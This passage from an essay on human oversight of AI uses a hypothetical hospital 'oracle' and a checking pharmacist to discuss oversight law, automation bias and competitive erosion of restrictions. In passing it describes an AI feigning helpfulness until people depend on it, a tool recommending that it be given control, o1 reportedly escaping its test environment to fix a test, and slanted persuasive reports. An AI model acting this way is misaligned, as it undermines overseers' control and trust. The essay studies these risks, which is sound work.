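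If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the pharmacist catches 40% of them, 30 wrong answers go out with her signature on them. She deserves the blame for one of these if a competent pharmacist with the same time and information would probably have caught it. The hospital can test this by planting similar errors in the answers other pharmacists check. If hardly any of them find the errors, whoever designed the job is at fault.

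Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give users some responsibility too. Before a flight, a pilot should make sure, or rely on others to make sure, that the plane's systems will let him do what he ought to do, and designers should make it possible to check this. The pharmacist similarly ought to object if the hospital asks her to approve 400 answers a day. If she objects and her manager ignores her, responsibility for the missed errors moves to the manager.

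People without real choices also seem to feel less responsible. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash than those who had one. A nominal role could therefore leave the pharmacist formally responsible for an answer she doesn't feel responsible for, giving her less reason to check it.

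### What the law asks

Of the 41 policies on government algorithms that Green surveyed, 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven asked for human involvement to be "meaningful". He found that none of the seven precisely defined the word.

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Switching one patient's blood thinner would probably count as such a decision.

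Under a literal reading, the hospital could avoid the rule by having anyone approve the answer. European data protection authorities tried to close this gap in 2018 with guidance that oversight must be meaningful "rather than just a token gesture". They want the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. The UK's regulator has likewise said that a decision remains solely automated if a person has "rubberstamped" it. This guidance covers most of the hospital's first four questions, but not the fifth.

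The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated people's credit scores, and banks then decided whether to lend. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A system therefore stays within Article 22 if the person making the later decision nearly always follows its output.

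A test based on this reasoning can reward bad judgment if it measures only how often a person follows the system. If the pharmacist always defers to the oracle when they disagree, her decisions rely heavily on its answers. If she instead kept her own answer in a random half of the disagreements, her decisions would look more independent, but in the earlier example this raised the hospital's errors from 50 to 125 in 1,000.

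Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capabilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules don't apply yet, because an amending law has postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that other safety laws regulate, such as medical devices, so it would probably apply to the hospital's oracle.

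Under Article 14, oversight should aim to prevent or minimise risks, but the hospital doesn't have to show that the answers its staff overturn are usually wrong. Green would make agencies publish similar evidence before adopting an algorithm for important decisions. The evidence would have to show that people can oversee the algorithm in the proposed way and that the algorithm improves their decisions, and the public would have to approve. For the hospital, this could mean first testing the arrangement with planted errors.

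### Whether the role is worth its cost

Suppose the hospital gives the pharmacist everything she needs, and she still makes fewer good decisions than the oracle would alone. One view is that her role is then artificial, because the hospital withholds the oracle's better answer so that she has something to decide. In the earlier example of the rash, hiding the system's ranking led to 16 fewer correct diagnoses in every 100. Those patients got the wrong diagnosis so that a person could exercise judgment, and it is hard to imagine them agreeing to this.

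The opposing view is that a human role has value beyond accuracy. The pharmacist may know things about a patient that the oracle doesn't, someone has to be accountable for the decision, the staff need to keep their skills, and people should choose the goals. These are separate arguments, and not all of them justify withholding an answer.

The argument about aims is the strongest. Suppose that for every 1,000 patients who switch to the new blood thinner, there would be six fewer strokes and nine more major bleeds. The switch is worthwhile only if one stroke is worse than 1.5 major bleeds. Patients will disagree about that, and more accurate information about the drug can't settle it. The pharmacist and her patients need the full figures to decide. If the oracle gave only a restricted answer such as "yes", it would hide the tradeoff and make the choice for them.

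The checker should have a role as long as she knows things about the patient that the oracle doesn't. If she knows that a patient has weak kidneys and the oracle doesn't, she should be able to overturn its answer. The hospital should often give the oracle the kidney results, but some things never get into the records, such as a patient's habit of skipping the evening dose.

Accountability requires someone who understands the oracle's limits and could have changed how the hospital uses it. That may be the head of the pharmacy or the committee that approved the oracle. Withholding the oracle's verdict from the pharmacist means she makes the decision herself, but it gives her no more control over the system.

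Maintaining the checker's skill is a better reason for withholding answers, but only until she has recorded her own. Suppose the pharmacist answers 50 of the year's 1,000 questions by herself to stay in practice. If she never sees the oracle's answers to them, she makes about 7.5 more errors than the oracle would (15% of 50). If practice keeps her accuracy at 80% when it would otherwise slip to 70%, it prevents ten errors whenever the oracle breaks down for 100 questions. On these numbers, the practice prevents as many errors as it causes only if there is a breakdown like this in at least three years out of four. But if she sees the oracle's answers after recording her own, and checks the disagreements before anyone acts, patients are no worse off. At ten minutes a question, her own answers take about eight hours a year, plus the time for those checks.

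The first view also assumes that the hospital knows the oracle's answer is better. It can know this only if someone has compared many of the oracle's answers with the truth, and even then the oracle might behave differently on the questions that matter most to it. If the pharmacist does this kind of audit and finds a serious pattern of errors, that can change how the hospital treats thousands of patients, whereas signing a single answer affects at most one patient and usually doesn't change that patient's treatment.

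The pharmacist could reasonably spend less time approving routine answers and more on audits, unusual patients and weighing the risk of strokes against the risk of bleeds. If nobody reviewed the routine answers, the GDPR would probably require the patients' explicit consent. When asking for consent, the hospital could tell patients how often the oracle is wrong with and without a pharmacist's approval, and some would probably still want a person to decide.

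## Whether the restrictions would last under pressure for speed

Suppose the hospital decides that the pharmacist's judgment is worth the trouble and makes her record her own answer before she sees the oracle's. It would then be under pressure to drop the rule in a winter when two of her colleagues are off sick and a neighbouring hospital has already dropped it. The 2012 Oxford paper on oracles warned that developers face the same problem, because a race to build advanced AI favours those who skimp on safety.

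A restriction can disappear without anyone deciding to abolish it. If it adds ten minutes to each answer, a hospital ward that has fallen behind might suspend it for a week. If the ward then catches up and no patient comes to harm, staff on other wards may ask why they still have to wait.

A week without harm is very weak evidence that suspending the rule is safe. If the rule prevents one serious error in every 2,000 answers, a ward that suspends it for 200 answers has a 90% chance of seeing no extra error. If ten wards try this, about nine will report success, and the tenth can attribute its error to bad luck.

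The damage is even harder to see when it happens in stages. Suppose the hospital shortens its checks five times, and the share of answers reaching the wards that are wrong rises from 1.0% to 1.2%, then 1.4%, and so on up to 2.0%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the first step by the usual statistical standard, the hospital would need to know which answers were wrong among some 43,000 from before the change and as many from after it. At 40 answers a day, that is more than four years' worth on each side. Comparing the last stage with the original takes only about 2,300 answers on each side, less than three months' worth. To see how much accuracy they have lost, managers should therefore compare current figures with the original ones rather than with last year's.

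### Depending on the oracle

Bringing a restriction back is harder than dropping it. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that people may come to depend on an oracle too much to turn it off, whatever it does. Well before that point, they may be too dependent on it to restrict it again.

Suppose the hospital gets 400 questions a day, starts with ten pharmacists, and limits the oracle to 40 of the questions. One pharmacist checks the oracle's answers, and the other nine answer 40 questions each. The hospital then lifts the limit and doesn't replace six pharmacists who retire. Two years later an audit finds a worrying pattern of errors, and the hospital wants to restore the limit. One of the four remaining pharmacists can check the oracle's 40 answers and the other three can answer 120 questions, which leaves 240 a day unanswered. The hospital can hire again, but it may wait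 years for experienced staff.

An oracle with aims of its own would have good reason to be as helpful as possible until the hospital depended on it. A lasting limit on its answers prevents this dependence because the hospital has to keep all ten pharmacists, but its managers had hoped to save money on those salaries.

### The argument that advisers become agents

The most basic restriction on an oracle is that it only answers questions. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that competition will gradually remove this restriction too. In his terms, a tool AI computes and advises, while people approve and carry out every action. The idea goes back to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2011 gave Google Maps as an example. Google Maps scores the possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to accept or reject, whereas an agent would do the same calculation and then drive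 the car itself.

Branwen's economic argument starts with time. If people account for a share h of the time a process takes, and everything else becomes k times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

times faster. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Suppose an answer takes 24 minutes, of which the pharmacist takes 12 and the software 12. Making the software 100 times faster cuts the total to 12.12 minutes, so the process is only about twice as fast. Removing the pharmacist at that point cuts it to 0.12 minutes, which is another hundredfold. The faster the oracle gets, the more the hospital gains by removing her.

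The person may also stop adding anything. Branwen's best example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of a computer. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players mostly picked among moves the program suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. This happened faster in chess than it would elsewhere, because chess has clear results and mistakes don't harm patients.

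Branwen also argues that agents will be better at thinking, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. Suppose a laboratory wants to know at which of 1,000 concentrations a drug starts to form crystals. A system that picks each test itself can try the middle concentration, discard half the range, and repeat until it finds the answer in ten tests. It would need hundreds of tests to be as precise if somebody else chose them at random. Branwen adds that an agent can always choose only to answer, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. This assumes that the agent has learned when not to act.

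*Tools want to become agents* describes another way the restrictions could be lost. If a hospital asks a tool how best to reduce strokes with the hospital's existing resources, those resources include the tool, which may be more capable than anyone on the staff. The best plan could therefore be to give the system control of the pharmacy software. The system could recommend this without wanting power, simply because it judged its own abilities accurately. Limiting it to a fixed list of answers would block such a recommendation, but an oracle free to write three pages could argue for it persuasively.

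### Replies from defenders of tools

Branwen's point about learning is weaker than his point about time. Most of his examples are actions inside a computer, such as choosing which part of an image to examine, how long to keep calculating or which data to train on. Developers can let an oracle do all of this and still limit its output to answers. The hospital's oracle would lose something if it couldn't order a blood test, but it could ask the pharmacist to order one.

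Defenders of tools also point out that language models learned most of what they know by predicting a fixed body of text, without acting on anything. This supports their view of where intelligence comes from, but it doesn't make a restriction more likely to last. Branwen observes that GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, could imitate agents well because people who pursue goals had written so much of its training text. A developer can turn such a model into an agent by connecting it to other software, so someone in a hurry can change the restriction in an afternoon.

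In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that advanced AI does not have to be an agent. He expects a large collection of AI services, each doing a bounded task, some of which would develop new services. Agents would be one product among many. He holds that people can guide and monitor AI research without taking part in its fastest steps, and that competition gives them little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI.

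Amdahl's law gives some support to the last claim. Suppose the hospital takes 26 weeks to change its policy on blood thinners, including two weeks in which a committee debates the oracle's report. Abolishing the debate would save less than 8% of that time. Pressure for speed is therefore much stronger on the pharmacist who approves 40 answers a day than on the committee that meets twice a year. But Drexler also accepts that competition may favour systems that produce perversely appealing messages, so the committee could keep its debate and still decide based on a slanted report.

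He also expects that nobody will be able to confine most of the world's AI capacity, because so many systems will exist. For example, if a hospital restricts its own oracle, its doctors could still use another one on their phones.

### What the spread of agents shows

AI companies have put great effort into agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book warning against superhuman AI, attributes this to business sense and user demand. It also argues that training a system to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, and cites OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. The page argues for one side and gives no figures on adoption.

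At the software company described earlier, the share of changes that no person reviewed nearly tripled as AI came to write most of the code. That is roughly what one would expect from Branwen's argument about time, although the company had also set its engineers an output target. It is weaker evidence about hospitals, because a pharmacist can't reverse a bleed the way a programmer can reverse a bad change the next day.

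The company's figures also don't show that people must choose between approving everything and approving nothing. A trading firm can let a program place orders in microseconds and still limit which shares it trades and how much it may lose. Such limits don't slow trading on an ordinary day, so competition gives firms less reason to drop them. But they can fail. In 2012, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital hundreds of millions of dollars within an hour. Branwen is not surprised that people struggle to step in during such failures, since a firm in that business could not stay profitable if it let many people hold up its programs.

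### Restrictions that users can switch off

In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google added study or learning modes to their AI assistants. These modes restrict the assistant by having it ask guiding questions and give hints instead of going straight to the full answer. When ChatGPT's study mode launched in July 2025, students could switch it off at any time.

None of the three companies appears to have published how often students switch the mode off partway through a problem. That figure would matter more than the number of students who have tried the mode, because even a small chance of switching it off on each problem becomes a large one over many problems. If a student has a 2% chance of switching it off on each problem and never switches it back on, the chance that she is still using it is 36% after 50 problems and 13% after 100. If the mode instead came back on with every new problem,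 she would switch it off on only 2% of them.

A user is most likely to switch off the restriction when she is stuck, which is when a hint would teach her the most. Users dislike the designs that make them think hardest, and the chess players who could request solutions kept requesting more even though they knew they relied on them too much. A company that sells an assistant also has little reason to keep the restriction if its users object, because a competitor's assistant will give them the whole answer.

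The closest thing to field evidence on bypassing comes from Harvard's CS50 course, where students moved their questions from the forum that staff could see to private chats with the Duck. The course had provided the Duck, so this doesn't show how many people would evade a restriction they were supposed to obey. A hospital could measure that by counting how often its staff accept an answer within seconds of the button unlocking, or submit a blank or copied first answer.

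### Losing influence without deciding to

In all these examples, a human role shrinks although nobody has chosen to remove it. In *Position*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) make the same argument about society as a whole and call the result gradual disempowerment. People have influence over companies and governments partly because those institutions need their work. A state has less reason to represent its citizens if its tax revenue comes from AI profits instead of their wages. AI could also give that state more influence over what its citizens read and believe, making it harder for them to organise. Kulveit and colleagues say that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan that would.

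Route-finding apps are a small example of how advice can take control without removing anyone's choice. Each driver may ignore the route, but when thousands follow it, the app largely determines where the traffic goes. The drivers never agreed to this, and one driver taking another route won't change it. Branwen notes that people regularly accuse such apps of making traffic worse in places like Los Angeles.

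*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds much of the wider argument unconvincing. Even if nobody earned wages, people would still own the companies and machines and receive the income. If AI systems did earn money, governments could take more than half of it in tax. Most people might lose their influence, but a few owners and officials would keep theirs, so power would be concentrated rather than lost by everyone. The post's guess is that everyone losing control of technically aligned AI systems, meaning ones that do what people intend, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

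This is a good reply to the claim about humanity as a whole, but it is weaker in the pharmacist's case, because the pharmacist would not be among the few.

The post also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent and an aligned system might serve them better than they serve themselves. The previous section reached a similar conclusion about routine answers. But the hospital needs a way to find out whether its oracle is aligned, and if it has already cut its checks, it would have to rely on the oracle's own answers.

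The post also objects that a gradual problem leaves time to respond once people understand it better. That helps only if they are still able to respond by then. Staff at the hospital with four pharmacists understand their problem but still have 240 unanswered questions a day.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, considers Kulveit and colleagues' scenario implausible. In that scenario, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička argues that people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. He borrows a metaphor from the historian Roland, in which a technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. He adds that some of the most serious disruption may come from how people react to the expected arrival of very powerful AI, not only from the AI itself.

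Nurses could strike over the oracle, and patients could demand a pharmacist. Jedlička's historical cases illustrate how such resistance can arise, but not how likely it is. Resistance also depends on people noticing a problem. A fatal overdose that reaches the newspapers might restore the hospital's checks within a week, but five small reductions in checking time would probably provoke nobody. A backlash is therefore better protection against visible mistakes than against an oracle that slowly steers its readers.

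### What could hold a restriction in place

Branwen concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the move to agents in some fields. A law binds every hospital in a country, so none falls behind the others by obeying it. But governments also compete, and a country that makes its hospitals wait may worry about falling behind one that doesn't. The EU has already postponed its rules on human oversight.

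Pharmacists could also bind themselves through their professional body, which could make it misconduct to approve a dose without calculating it first. A pharmacist could then refuse to skip the step, and her manager couldn't easily replace her with someone who would skip it. But the rule wouldn't apply to the person who sets her workload. If she were given 400 answers a day, she would have to either break the rule or leave patients waiting, and if she broke it, she would be the one to lose her licence.

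Liability puts the cost of errors on the hospital instead. If the own-answer rule takes ten minutes per answer and stops one serious error in 2,000 answers, it takes about 333 hours of work to prevent each error. If each error does damage equivalent to 5,000 hours of work, the rule is well worth keeping. But if injured patients win full compensation in only one case in 20, the hospital expects to pay the equivalent of 250 hours per error, so it saves money by dropping the rule. If they win in one case in ten, it expects to pay the equivalent of 500 hours and keeps the rule.

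But liability can also work against the restriction. A pharmacist who overrules an oracle that is right 95% of the time, and harms a patient by doing so, will struggle to defend her decision in court. If she follows the oracle and it is wrong, she can say she relied on the most accurate source available, so the hospital's lawyers may well advise her to follow it every time.

An agreement between developers would address the race directly. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is fairly optimistic about cooperation, since there are few leading companies and they deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose two developers each earn 3 a quarter if both restrict their systems and 2 if neither does. If only one does, it earns 0 and the other earns 5. Cheating gains a developer 2 in each quarter until the other notices and retaliates, and costs it 1 in every quarter after that. If a developer values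 each quarter at δ times the one before, and cheating goes unnoticed for n quarters, keeping the agreement pays when

δⁿ ≥ 2/3.

δ has to be at least 0.67 if the other developer notices after one quarter, and at least 0.90 if it takes a year. A restriction on answers is easy to remove and hard to observe from outside, so detection could be slow. A developer that expects the winner of the race to take everything will also care very little about later quarters, so its δ will be low.

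The remaining option is to design restrictions that produce better answers than having none, so that the hospital would keep them out of self-interest. Requiring the pharmacist to give her own answer first can work this way. In the earlier example, checking the disagreements took 46 hours and prevented 40 errors, or just over an hour per error, not counting the time she spent on her own answers.

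The advantage shrinks as the oracle improves. If the oracle is right 99.5% of the time and the pharmacist is still right 80% of the time, they disagree on 203 questions in 1,000, and the oracle is wrong on only four of them. She now spends about ten hours checking for each error she finds, and a manager who looks at the timesheets will see 199 checks that changed nothing. The advantage of having human players in advanced chess shrank in the same way as chess programs improved. Requiring a formal proof would be more likely to survive competition, because a program does most of the checking and the pharmacist spends almost no time on it, but few of the hospital's questions have provable answers.
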